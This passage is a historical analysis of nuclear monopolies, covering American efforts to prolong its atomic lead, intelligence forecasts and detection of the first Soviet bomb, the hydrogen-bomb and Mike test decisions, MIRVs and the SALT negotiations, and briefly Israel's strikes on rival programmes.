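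Historians disagree about how close the United States came to preventive war and what held it back, but those cited here all see American restraint as heavily dependent on circumstances. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), finds that preventive thinking was widespread in the early atomic age and extended well beyond the "lunatic fringe". He attributes much of the caution around 1950 to a belief that the country was not yet strong enough for a showdown. Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel, in *War for Peace* (1990), also find that officials took preventive war seriously, and follow the question to 1955. Gentile argues that preventive thinking began before the Soviet test, with a theory of air power that favoured striking first.

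Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), gives a much larger role to a growing belief that using nuclear weapons was wrong. She points out that fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain why the United States held back when it alone had the bomb. But the shortage of bombs and the Soviet army in Europe can explain much of this restraint without a taboo.

The period from 1950 to 1954 should be a better test of why the United States did not attack, because its arsenal was growing and the Soviet Union could not yet do comparable damage in return. If a shortage of bombs had been the only restraint, the temptation to attack should have increased, and to some extent it did, as Truman's journal and the study group's proposal of 1954 show. Truman and Eisenhower still refused. Moral and political objections probably mattered more in those years than before 1949, when practical obstacles were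 enough to rule out a quick victory. But Western Europe remained exposed and nobody had found a way to govern a defeated Soviet Union, so the record does not show what an American President would have done if a war had looked winnable without heavy losses or an unmanageable occupation.

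## How the United States tried to prolong the monopoly and met its end, 1943 to 1954

To prolong its atomic monopoly, the American government kept its methods secret, bought up uranium ore and guarded its laboratories against spies. The ore purchases probably delayed the Soviet Union somewhat. But the secrecy hurt Britain, an ally, the most, and Soviet agents were copying Western atomic research before the Manhattan Project began. The monopoly ended almost four years before the date American intelligence considered most likely.

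### Secrecy and the break with Britain

In 1941 British physicists were ahead of the Americans in theory, and their findings helped persuade Washington that a bomb was feasible. By 1943 the Americans had a far larger project and had mostly stopped sharing its results. Churchill wanted access restored. In the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, he and Roosevelt promised that their countries would not use the bomb against each other, and that neither would use it on anyone else or pass information to third parties without the other's consent. Churchill also let the American President decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. A year later, the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat.

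Congress knew of neither promise when it passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act made almost all information about atomic weapons and their materials secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Anyone who passed on such information with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also barred exchanges of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. According to the *Official History of the USAEC*, the commission had to own all nuclear facilities and fissionable material, which left private companies with little to sell.

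The Act made no exception for Britain. Senator McMahon, its author, later said he would have written it differently if he had known about the wartime agreements. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. In January 1948, it agreed to give up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, and to leave more of the shared ore to the Americans, in return for limited technical information. Britain tested its own bomb on 3 October 1952. Congress relaxed the Act's ban on sharing in 1954 and again in 1958.

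The government itself had published a good deal about the bomb project. On 12 August 1945 it released the Smyth Report, an official history by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Groves approved it, partly to show scientists what they could and could not discuss. The report left out the design of the bomb but explained which methods of producing fissile material had worked, including the manufacture of plutonium in reactors. A later edition dropped a sentence about an unexpected effect that had nearly stopped the American reactors. Soviet translators reportedly noticed the omission and concluded that the effect mattered.

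After Hiroshima, no law could keep secret the most useful fact, that a bomb could be made. Soviet scientists knew this for certain, as Steury (2005) points out in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

### The attempt to corner uranium

In June 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium ore, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Gordin reports in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. Ord puts its share of high-grade ore at about 90 per cent by the end of the war.

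The scheme did some harm to the Soviet programme. The best Western ore was more than half uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore containing 1 or 2 per cent, which meant mining and processing 50 to 100 tons of ore for each ton of uranium. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, said that uranium captured in Germany had brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year, which suggests how short of uranium he was.

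But "known uranium" was a poor measure of what the Soviet Union could find. Before the war, uranium was used mainly to make a yellow pigment, so few people had looked for it. It turned out to be fairly common in low-grade ores, and by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining uranium in the Urals without Western intelligence knowing. It also controlled mines in eastern Germany and obtained ore from Czechoslovakia, and the trust could not buy up either supply.

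In July 1949 R. Gordon Arneson, who handled atomic affairs at the State Department, estimated annual Soviet production of uranium oxide at 570 to 850 tons. About four-fifths of it came from outside the Soviet Union. Arneson expected the deposits in Saxony to run out in about a year. Miners kept working there until 1990, and the region yielded more than 200,000 tons of uranium in total.

The purchases also harmed relations with the Soviet Union. Moscow learned of them in February 1945, probably from the British diplomat Donald Maclean, and so had evidence that its wartime allies were working against it.

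### What the Soviet Union gained from spying

In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave Moscow a summary of the British findings at about the time they reached American scientists. By March 1943 Soviet physicists knew from espionage that a reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb. Theodore Hall and Klaus Fuchs, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, later supplied detailed descriptions of the implosion design used at Nagasaki. One Soviet estimate put the stolen material at 10,000 typewritten pages in total.

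American security failed partly because the Soviet Union recruited people who already had access. Most of them acted out of political conviction, and some were offended by offers of money. Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British mission, and Groves accepted British assurances about him. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, long after he had handed over the most important information.

Both Ord and Burr (2009) report estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The higher figure comes mainly from the news about plutonium, which Soviet scientists would otherwise have learned only from the Smyth Report 29 months later. They could not have used all of that head start, since the programme had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. The bomb's design details may have saved less time than their fame suggests. Fuchs had delivered them by October 1945, but the first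 Soviet production reactor did not start until June 1948, so the designers had well over two years to work on the problem themselves.

The bomb tested in 1949 was nevertheless a close copy of the American one. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* describes how Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the programme, telephoned an observer of the 1946 American tests and asked whether the explosion looked like the American ones.

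### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

The table lists the main forecasts. The CIA or its immediate predecessor produced all those from October 1946 onwards except the British one, and other agencies helped prepare the last.

| Forecast made | By | Expected date | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | Three or four years to reach the American position of that month | The science was widely known, and nobody could corner the uranium |
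| September 1945 | Groves | Seven to ten years at a peacetime pace | Three years for the science, longer for the industry |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years, if the work was completely secret | Soviet industry was in ruins and its engineers were poor |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 | Soviet talent, motives, industry and access to uranium |
| October 1946 | US intelligence | Between 1950 and 1953 | Past Soviet and German work, and American experience |
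| December 1947 | CIA | Not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 | Shortages of ore and equipment |
| July 1948 | British intelligence | January 1951 | Limited uranium |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1953, with mid-1950 remotely possible | The same reasoning as in December 1947 |
| July 1949 | CIA and other agencies | Mid-1953, with mid-1950 possible | Evidence of heavy-water production and an extraction plant |

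Bush and Conant's estimate came closest. Four years from September 1944, plus the ten months the United States then still needed to reach its own first test, gives July 1949, one month before the Soviet explosion. They were partly lucky, because their estimate was for any country with good scientists and they could not have foreseen how much Soviet spies would contribute.

Groves had seen more of the Manhattan Project than anyone else, yet his forecasts were among the worst. Gordin finds that people with access to more secrets generally expected the monopoly to last longer. Groves knew about the ore purchases, and as an engineer he thought the factories were harder to copy than the physics. He was right that ore and industry would delay the Soviet Union most, but he did not allow for Stalin's willingness to deprive the civilian economy of resources to pay for a bomb. His low opinion of Soviet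 scientists was harder to justify. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a RAND study of Soviet papers from 1939 and 1940 that found Soviet nuclear physics was then as advanced as any other country's.

Bethe and Seitz's forecast was two years too late, but if spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, the forecast was close to when the Soviets would have succeeded without spies.

### Why the official estimate slipped

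In June 1947 intelligence analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The United States had taken about two years and seven months to get from that reactor to the Trinity test. The analysts counted forward from June 1947 at the same pace and arrived at January 1950, which they called the absolute lower limit for a first Soviet bomb.

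American experience was a very good guide to how long the Soviet Union would take to get from its first reactor to its first test, though Steury considers it a poor guide to Soviet progress. Kurchatov's first reactor started on 25 December 1946, and the Soviet test followed two years and eight months later. The analysts had the interval right but counted from a date about five months too late.

The analysts then moved away from this nearly correct answer, mainly because of their estimate of the Soviet supply of uranium ore. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, had reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of metal a month. Wartime aerial photographs supported the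 source's account of the plant. The analysts noted that the shipments pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but decided that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore to supply them.

Even by their own figures, a shortage of ore was a weak reason to expect the first Soviet bomb to come late. They estimated that the Soviet Union already had 514 tons of uranium oxide. According to Ord, the American wartime plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes of uranium and produced several bombs. A shortage of ore could limit the Soviet stockpile in the 1950s, but by this comparison there was probably enough for the first test.

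The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) told Truman that earlier figures for Soviet uranium had been too low. The agency raised its forecast of the Soviet stockpile for 1955 but did not change its estimated date for the first bomb. It had also learned that Soviet leaders were seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947, which must have made a late date easier to believe.

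A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs heavy water or very pure graphite to slow its neutrons. By July 1949 the Americans had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. Arneson explained that heavy-water reactors alone could not produce enough plutonium before mid-1951. He said there were not even low-grade rumours of suitable graphite, though he did not rule out that the Soviets had it. The Soviet Union was in fact using graphite, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains. The Americans also had evidence of a finished plant that looked designed to extract plutonium, but Arneson suggested that the Soviets might have built it before they had anything to extract.

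Soviet atomic energy also received little attention. Of about 80 formal estimates that the CIA's analytical office produced between 1946 and 1949, none dealt solely with it. The analysts made no allowance for espionage, and according to Steury, they still believed in July 1950, after Fuchs had gone to prison, that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from it. According to Gordin, forecasters said in 1945 that a Soviet bomb was five years away, and in 1948 they said it was still five years away.

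### Detecting the test

The United States detected the Soviet test because a few officials had prepared for one that intelligence agencies did not expect. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, was among those who pressed for a detection system, and in September 1947 General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the job to the air force. An interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, only months before the test.

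On 3 September 1949 a WB-29 weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters to catch radioactive dust. A Geiger counter at the base registered an unusual amount of radiation. It was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, still listed volcanic activity and gas from the American plutonium plant at Hanford as possible explanations.

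More flights collected more dust, and the British sent up aircraft when the Americans warned them that the air mass was passing north of Scotland. The Navy found fission products in rainwater it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington. Chemists could estimate the debris's age from its mixture of radioactive isotopes, and meteorologists traced the winds backwards. The investigators concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August. Bush, Oppenheimer and others reviewed the evidence and agreed.

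Meanwhile, a CIA paper issued on 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the Soviet explosion three days later. Stalin, who did not know that the Americans could detect a test, had wanted to keep the test secret so that they would not speed up their own programme. Without the filters, Washington might have gone on planning for a monopoly it no longer had.

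### What was ready for that day

In *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Truman (1949) assured the public that the government had always taken into account the probability that other nations would develop atomic energy. The preparations were less thorough than that suggests. Savage's *Memorandum by the Executive Secretary of the Policy Planning Staff* records that George Kennan, the State Department's head of planning, called four colleagues to his office at 5.30 p.m. on 19 September to draft answers to the questions that would follow the President's announcement. They worked for two hours, and some continued at Kennan's house until eleven that night.

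Broader studies came later still. Air Force intelligence produced an early paper in October on Soviet ability to deliver atomic bombs. The interagency study published as the CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* also began that month and took until April 1950.

Two earlier pieces of planning did bear on the end of the monopoly. In January 1948 a presidential commission on air policy had recommended that the Air Force be ready for a possible atomic attack by the start of 1953, a deadline based on the mistaken forecasts. In July 1949 Truman had ordered a review of a military request to make more atomic bombs, and he approved the expansion in October. Making more bombs was the only response that could begin at once, because officials had already been considering it.

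### The hydrogen bomb decision

Strauss wanted a bigger response, and in early October he urged his fellow commissioners to make an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. The eight members who met from 28 to 30 October all opposed a crash programme.

The members thought there was a better than even chance of developing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but nobody yet had a workable design. Making tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, for the weapon would take up reactor capacity that could produce plutonium for atomic bombs. The members also objected to the weapon itself as a means of exterminating civilians, because its power had no upper limit and few military targets were large enough to need it. They thought that if the Soviet Union built and used one, the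 United States could retaliate with its stockpile of atomic bombs. They recommended expanding that stockpile and developing smaller bombs for use on the battlefield.

The committee split over what to promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States never to build the hydrogen bomb, whatever others did. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They argued that the pledge needed no inspectors, because building the bomb would require a test and the Americans could probably detect one. The United States had detected the Soviet atomic test a few weeks earlier, which made their argument much easier to believe.

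Three of the five commissioners also opposed the crash programme. The Joint Chiefs replied that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not. On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had asked to advise him, including Acheson, by then Secretary of State. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told they could, and decided within about seven minutes to go ahead.

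Truman announced only that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb. But stopping at research was hard. The advisers who led him to order a wider review of strategy had warned, in a passage quoted in *NSC 68*, that a successful test would greatly increase the pressure to produce and stockpile the weapon. They had no working design for it until the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and the physicist Edward Teller found one in early 1951.

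### NSC-68 and rearmament

The review became NSC-68. It recommended a build-up of both conventional and atomic forces but gave no cost. Truman had been holding defence spending to about $13 billion a year, and he did not approve the programme until September 1950, after war had broken out in Korea. Spending reached about $50 billion in fiscal year 1953. He probably would not have agreed to anything like that without the war.

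After underestimating how soon the Soviet Union would build its first bomb, American officials overestimated how quickly it would build more. NSC-68 projected that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by the middle of 1950 and 200 by the middle of 1954. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce bombs in quantity until 1953.

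By the Department of Energy's count, the American stockpile reached 1,703 bombs in 1954, ten times the figure for 1949.

### The proposal to postpone the first thermonuclear test

The United States planned to test its first thermonuclear device, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952. The device weighed about 80 tons and needed refrigeration equipment, so no aircraft could carry it. Officials expected to need about 18 months after a successful test to put usable bombs in the stockpile.

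In April 1952 the State Department appointed a panel of five consultants on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired it, and McGeorge Bundy, a young Harvard academic who later became President Kennedy's national security adviser, was its secretary. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Bush as a consultant at a meeting that May, which Nitze and other officials also attended. Bush was especially keen to postpone the test.

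The panel proposed postponing Mike and using the delay to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither side would test a thermonuclear device. This revived Fermi and Rabi's idea and avoided the main obstacle to international control in 1946, the inspection of Soviet territory. The panel argued that a successful test would spur the Soviet effort and that Soviet scientists might learn something from its fallout. It also thought that the next President, who would be elected on 4 November, should make such an important decision.

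Senior officials rejected the idea. When a National Security Council committee discussed it in October, Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett said its members should put it out of their minds and destroy any papers about it. American troops were fighting in Korea, years of talks on atomic control had produced nothing, and officials feared the Soviet Union would use a pause to get ahead. Truman would have preferred the test to fall after the election, but he did not order a delay.

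Mike exploded on schedule, with about twice the force its planners had expected. Eisenhower, then President-elect, learned about it from a top secret memorandum by the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.

### How long the second monopoly lasted

The length of the thermonuclear monopoly depends on what counts as a thermonuclear bomb. On 12 August 1953, 284 days after Mike, the Soviet Union tested a device that used fusion. It yielded about 400 kilotons, most of it from fission, and its design could not have been scaled up indefinitely. But unlike Mike, it was small enough for a bomber to carry. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb comparable in principle to Mike on 22 November 1955, just over three years after the American test.

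The American lead in usable hydrogen bombs lasted less than 21 months, from the Bravo test at Bikini on 1 March 1954 to the Soviet test of 1955. In Bravo, the United States exploded a 15-megaton device that engineers could turn into a practical bomb.

### Did the United States miss a chance?

Bundy made the best-known case that it did in *The Missed Chance to Stop the H-Bomb* (1982) and later in his book *Danger and Survival* (1988). He had been the panel's secretary, so he was defending advice he had helped write. He mainly complained that Washington never asked Moscow. A test ban would have been easy to check, the United States already had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, and the government knew both facts. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, four months after Mike, so even a short postponement would have allowed the Americans to ask his successors.

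The argument against Bundy rests largely on Soviet evidence. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. Soviet scientists had been working on their first design since 1948, and they later said they had learned nothing useful from Mike's fallout. A ban would also have been hard to define. The Soviet device of 1953 lay between an atomic and a hydrogen bomb, and two weeks after Mike the United States tested a pure fission bomb of about 500 kilotons. The two countries could have kept a ban on thermonuclear tests and still built bombs large enough to destroy most cities.

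Sakharov's judgement makes an agreement with Stalin look very unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about the men who replaced him. Asking would also have risked little. If the Mike test had been delayed by six months, and the 18 months of further work had followed as planned, the United States would have had usable bombs by about November 1954, a year before the Soviet test of 1955. Officials in 1952 could not know that they had so much time, and their last forecast of Soviet progress had been wrong by years. They could still have studied the effects of a delay before rejecting the idea, instead of proposing to destroy the papers.

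In 1954, fallout from the Bravo test injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and several governments called for an end to testing. This reopened the question, and Eisenhower's National Security Council considered a moratorium that year but decided against one.

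## American multiple-warhead missiles, 1968 to 1979

Sixteen years after refusing to postpone its first hydrogen-bomb test, the United States faced a similar choice about a new kind of missile. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) allow one missile to attack several targets. The United States began testing them in August 1968, when the Soviet Union had nothing comparable. President Richard Nixon's administration preferred to keep this lead rather than trade it for a ban. By the late 1970s, the Soviet Union had more warheads on its land-based missiles than the United States did, and many American strategists feared that American land-based missiles could not survive an attack.

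### How MIRVs favour the attacker

A MIRVed missile carries its warheads on a small platform with a guidance computer and low-thrust engines. After the main rocket burns out, the platform points itself at the first target, releases a warhead, then manoeuvres and releases the next. The targets can be hundreds of kilometres apart. The Polaris A-3, an American submarine missile of 1964, already carried three warheads, but they all fell around the same target.

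The United States and the Soviet Union kept most of their land-based missiles in silos, underground launchers hardened against blast. A warhead has to explode very close to a silo to destroy it, so accuracy matters more than explosive power, according to Brendan Green and Austin Long in *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016). In the 1960s accuracy was poor. An attacker would have needed several weapons for each target and would have run out before destroying the enemy's missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*.

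MIRVs increased the number of silos that one missile could be expected to destroy. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and the attacker aims two warheads at each silo it attacks. If each warhead has a probability p of destroying the silo, the silo survives both with probability (1 − p)². A missile with m warheads can attack m/2 silos, so on average it destroys m/2 × [1 − (1 − p)²] of them. The values of p in the table are assumptions.

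| Warheads per missile | Chance that each destroys its silo (p) | Missiles the attacker fires | Silos destroyed | Attacker's missiles left | Defender's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 480 | 0 | 520 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 667 | 360 | 333 | 640 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 667 | 750 | 333 | 250 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 667 | 960 | 333 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 200 | 960 | 800 | 40 |

An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each cannot destroy more missiles than it fires, however accurate they are. With three warheads per missile, it destroys more than it fires once p is above about 0.42. The second row shows that extra warheads are not enough without accuracy. The calculation overstates the attacker's success, because the first explosion may wreck the second warhead on its way in, and a missile that fails in flight loses all its warheads.

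MIRVs also make a silo a better target, since one hit can destroy three or ten warheads. McGeorge Bundy called a MIRVed missile in a silo a "good killer, but not a good survivor" (quoted in Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). If both sides have accurate MIRVed missiles in silos, each does better by firing first, and each knows the same is true of the other. Submarines at sea would survive such an attack, so neither side could expect to escape retaliation altogether.

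### The American lead

President Lyndon Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965. The main public argument for it was that many warheads arriving together could overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was expected to build. The Soviet system ended up covering only Moscow and was not in service until 1974. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add warheads without building more missiles. Green and Long cite Ted Greenwood's book *Making the MIRV*, which found that the Air Force turned to MIRVs only when its case for a larger missile force had become hopeless.

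The United States first tested its multiple-warhead (MIRV) missiles on 16 August 1968. In June 1970 the Air Force had its first ten Minuteman III missiles ready in North Dakota, each with three warheads. A submarine with MIRVed Poseidon missiles went on patrol in March 1971. The Soviet Union began MIRV tests in the summer of 1973 and deployed MIRVed missiles on land in 1974 or 1975, but it had none at sea until 1977. The American monopoly on land lasted four or five years, about as long as the atomic monopoly.

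The American monopoly on MIRVs was much weaker because the Soviet Union already had a second-strike capability and the first American MIRVs were poor weapons against silos. The Minuteman III's warheads yielded 170 kilotons each, compared with 1.2 megatons for the single warhead on earlier missiles, and the Poseidon's yielded only 40 kilotons. The United States gained mostly in numbers, as its strategic warheads roughly doubled between 1970 and 1978, to almost 10,000.

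### The offers of 1969 and 1970

Johnson had hoped to open the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in the autumn of 1968, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August prevented it. Raymond Garthoff, an American official who worked on the talks, later argued that Johnson would have been prepared to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and missile defences.

The strongest supporter of a ban under Nixon was Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and chief negotiator at SALT. In the spring of 1969 he proposed that both countries "stop where we are" by building no more land-based launchers and giving up MIRVs and missile defences. He warned that an agreement that left out some weapons would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

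His agency had good reason to expect that MIRVs would eventually favour the Soviet Union, which had much larger missiles. It predicted that by 1978 each Soviet SS-9 could carry eight warheads, so 400 of them could send 3,200 accurate warheads at the American silos. Two aides to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, came to support the plan, but Nixon forbade Smith to present it to the Soviets. When exploratory talks opened in Helsinki that November, the American delegation had no permission to raise MIRVs, and the Soviet delegation did not raise them either.

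In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, that called on the United States and the Soviet Union to immediately stop deploying offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The resolution did not bind Nixon, but his negotiators proposed a MIRV ban that month, and the Soviet delegation responded with its own proposal for a ban.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
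|---|---|---|
| Testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each government wanted to ban the step that the other still had to take. The American terms would have banned testing, which would have stopped the Soviet programme at the start because the Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV. The United States had nearly finished testing and could have kept making MIRVs, ready to install if the agreement collapsed. The American terms would also have required inspectors to look inside the upper stages of Soviet missiles, whose design was top secret. The Soviet terms would have banned production but allowed testing, so the Soviet Union could have caught up in testing while American production lines stood idle. The United States would have had no way to check that Soviet factories were idle too.

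Kieninger argues that the White House added inspection to satisfy Congress with an offer Moscow was sure to refuse. The documents he cites support this. In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue on which "we really want to hold the line". John McCloy, who chaired the President's outside advisory committee on arms control, complained to Nixon in June 1970 that the offer could be called unreasonable, and doubted that the two sides could agree to give up MIRVs later if they dropped the subject then. Pickering, a State Department official, records in *Meeting with the GAC* that the committee also urged another effort to reach an acceptable ban.

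### Why the administration kept its lead

Nixon regretted the loss of American superiority. He recalled in 1972 that the United States had been ahead by ten to one during the Cuban missile crisis. He knew that the country would not pay for another such build-up, but thought better technology could make up for the lost numbers. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from June 1969 records him saying that "First strike, counterforce can be an asset" (counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons). The notes are fragmentary, so it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it.

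The Pentagon argued that it needed MIRVs as insurance because it could not be sure of detecting an expansion of Soviet missile defences. This argument also gave the White House a motive to resist a ban on missile defences, which would have removed the best case for MIRVs. The Joint Chiefs objected that a moratorium on MIRV testing meant trusting "an unpredictable adversary". Kissinger told Nixon that a moratorium would limit his options, and he hoped to use arms talks to obtain Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War.

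Green and Long think that the wider contest with the Soviet Union explains American policy better than pressure from the armed services. Much of the Navy and parts of the Air Force were unenthusiastic about MIRVs. In Green and Long's account, officials believed that allies and rivals watched the nuclear balance closely, and that a country that seemed to be falling behind would lose influence even if it could still destroy its enemy.

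In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences to two sites each. They also signed a five-year agreement on offensive missiles that allowed the Soviet Union many more launchers than the United States. The agreement did not limit MIRVs, and the administration saw MIRVs as America's compensation for having fewer launchers. Kissinger told senators he was confident that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the five years, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

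Officials had some warning that their lead in MIRVs would be short. The CIA had seen the first signs of a Soviet programme by June 1969. Kissinger called this a "massive problem", because it strengthened the case for the ban he was trying to prevent. Yet in 1974 James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, announced that Soviet MIRV tests had begun much sooner than the United States had expected.

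### A falling price

The American lead quickly became less useful in negotiations once the Soviet programme was under way. In March 1973 Kissinger said privately that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would create "an unbelievable strategic problem". Two months later he asked Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to stop testing them on land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger later admitted to Schlesinger that the American position was so cynical he was embarrassed to put it forward.

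The United States and the Soviet Union tried again in March 1974 to agree on limits for MIRVed missiles. According to Kieninger, the talks failed because Brezhnev insisted on equal limits. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger says that Brezhnev offered limits of 1,100 for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union, and that Washington found the margin too small because the Soviet Union was ahead in other categories. In both accounts, the United States wanted a larger advantage than Brezhnev would accept. At Vladivostok that November, President Gerald Ford accepted an equal ceiling of 1,320.

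On 3 December 1974, nine days after the Vladivostok meeting, Kissinger told reporters at a background briefing, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) gives the full remark, which shows that he meant in 1969 and 1970. He did not say that he should have accepted a ban. In *Time* magazine, he rejected the argument that SALT had caused America's later strategic difficulties, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had since passed the 1,000 missiles that Washington found intolerable in 1974.

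### Larger missiles and vulnerable silos

The Soviet Union's heaviest missile, the SS-18, could eventually lift 8.8 tons of warheads and equipment, while a Minuteman III could lift roughly one ton. This difference had mattered much less when each missile carried one warhead, but MIRVs allowed the Soviet Union to use the extra capacity for more warheads. The SS-18 carried eight and later ten, and the smaller SS-19 carried six. By the late 1970s these two types accounted for almost 500 launchers and more than 3,000 warheads, compared with about 2,150 warheads on all American land-based missiles.

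The United States had 1,054 silos, so an attack with two warheads on each would have taken 2,108 warheads. If each warhead had a 0.8 chance of destroying its silo, about 40 American missiles would have survived. If the chance was 0.5, about 260 would have survived. The Committee on the Present Danger, a campaign group in which Paul Nitze was prominent, claimed that 90 per cent of the Minuteman force would be vulnerable well before the mid-1980s. Nitze and others feared that after such an attack, a President would have only bombers and submarines left to retaliate against Soviet cities, and would hold back to save American cities.

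This "window of vulnerability" depended on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which outsiders could only estimate, and on a Soviet leader willing to gamble that the United States would hold back. The 31 American submarines with Poseidon missiles could carry about 5,000 warheads at ten per missile. If only half the submarines had been at sea, about 2,500 warheads would have survived. A government study in 1977 concluded that an attack on the silos would leave the Soviet Union worse off in remaining missiles and warheads. Stansfield Turner, President Jimmy Carter's director of central intelligence, doubted that the vulnerability would tempt Moscow to strike, but thought it unacceptable for others to see the Soviet Union as superior. Pavel Podvig, in a 2008 article that Kieninger cites, denied that the window had existed.

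The alarm still shaped policy. In 1979 Carter approved the largest version of the new MX missile, which would carry ten warheads, and proposed moving the missiles among shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada. That June he and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty, which limited each side to 1,200 MIRVed ballistic missiles. Critics attacked the treaty for leaving American silos exposed. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put off ratifying it.

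### Whether a ban could have worked

A ban on multiple-warhead missiles became impossible to verify without inspectors only after testing was over, which weakens the possible defence of the American decision that nobody could have verified one. A missile that releases several warheads towards different targets behaves distinctively in flight, so satellites or radar could probably have detected the tests. After testing, only inspectors can tell a missile with three warheads from one with a single warhead, because the two look the same from outside. McCloy's committee and Kissinger's scientific advisers believed that intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors.

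The timing of a test ban therefore matters a great deal. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of MIRVed Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more over the next year. It finished testing in the summer of 1970, after which a ban on tests alone would have preserved an American monopoly. A ban would have been difficult even in 1969, because the Soviet Union was testing clusters of three warheads on the SS-9. These could not be aimed separately, but the two governments would have had to agree on whether the ban covered them.

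A second defence is that Moscow would have refused a ban. The Soviet government approved a MIRVed version of its heavy missile in 1969, and its April 1970 proposal would have allowed it to keep testing. Arbatov and Dvorkin, who give a Russian view in the volume on MIRVs, write that Moscow could not accept a test ban because it would have kept the Soviet Union from catching up. They also believe that successful limits then would have made the rivalry far less intense. Moscow wanted strict limits on missile defences, and a broader bargain might have included them. But the United States never offered to ban testing, production and deployment together, so the Soviet refusal of narrower terms is weak evidence of how Moscow would have answered that offer.

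Smith's plan might well have failed, but trying it in June 1969 would have carried little risk. The United States could have paused its tests while it put the plan to the Soviet Union and watched for Soviet tests. If it detected any or received no answer, it could have resumed testing and would still have been ahead.

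## Israel's regional nuclear monopoly and its strikes on rival programmes

Israel has tried to preserve its nuclear monopoly by force rather than trade it away, bombing nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran since 1981. No other state in the Middle East is known to have built a nuclear bomb, but scholars disagree about how much the bombing contributed to this. In November 2026 international inspectors still could not confirm where Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium was.

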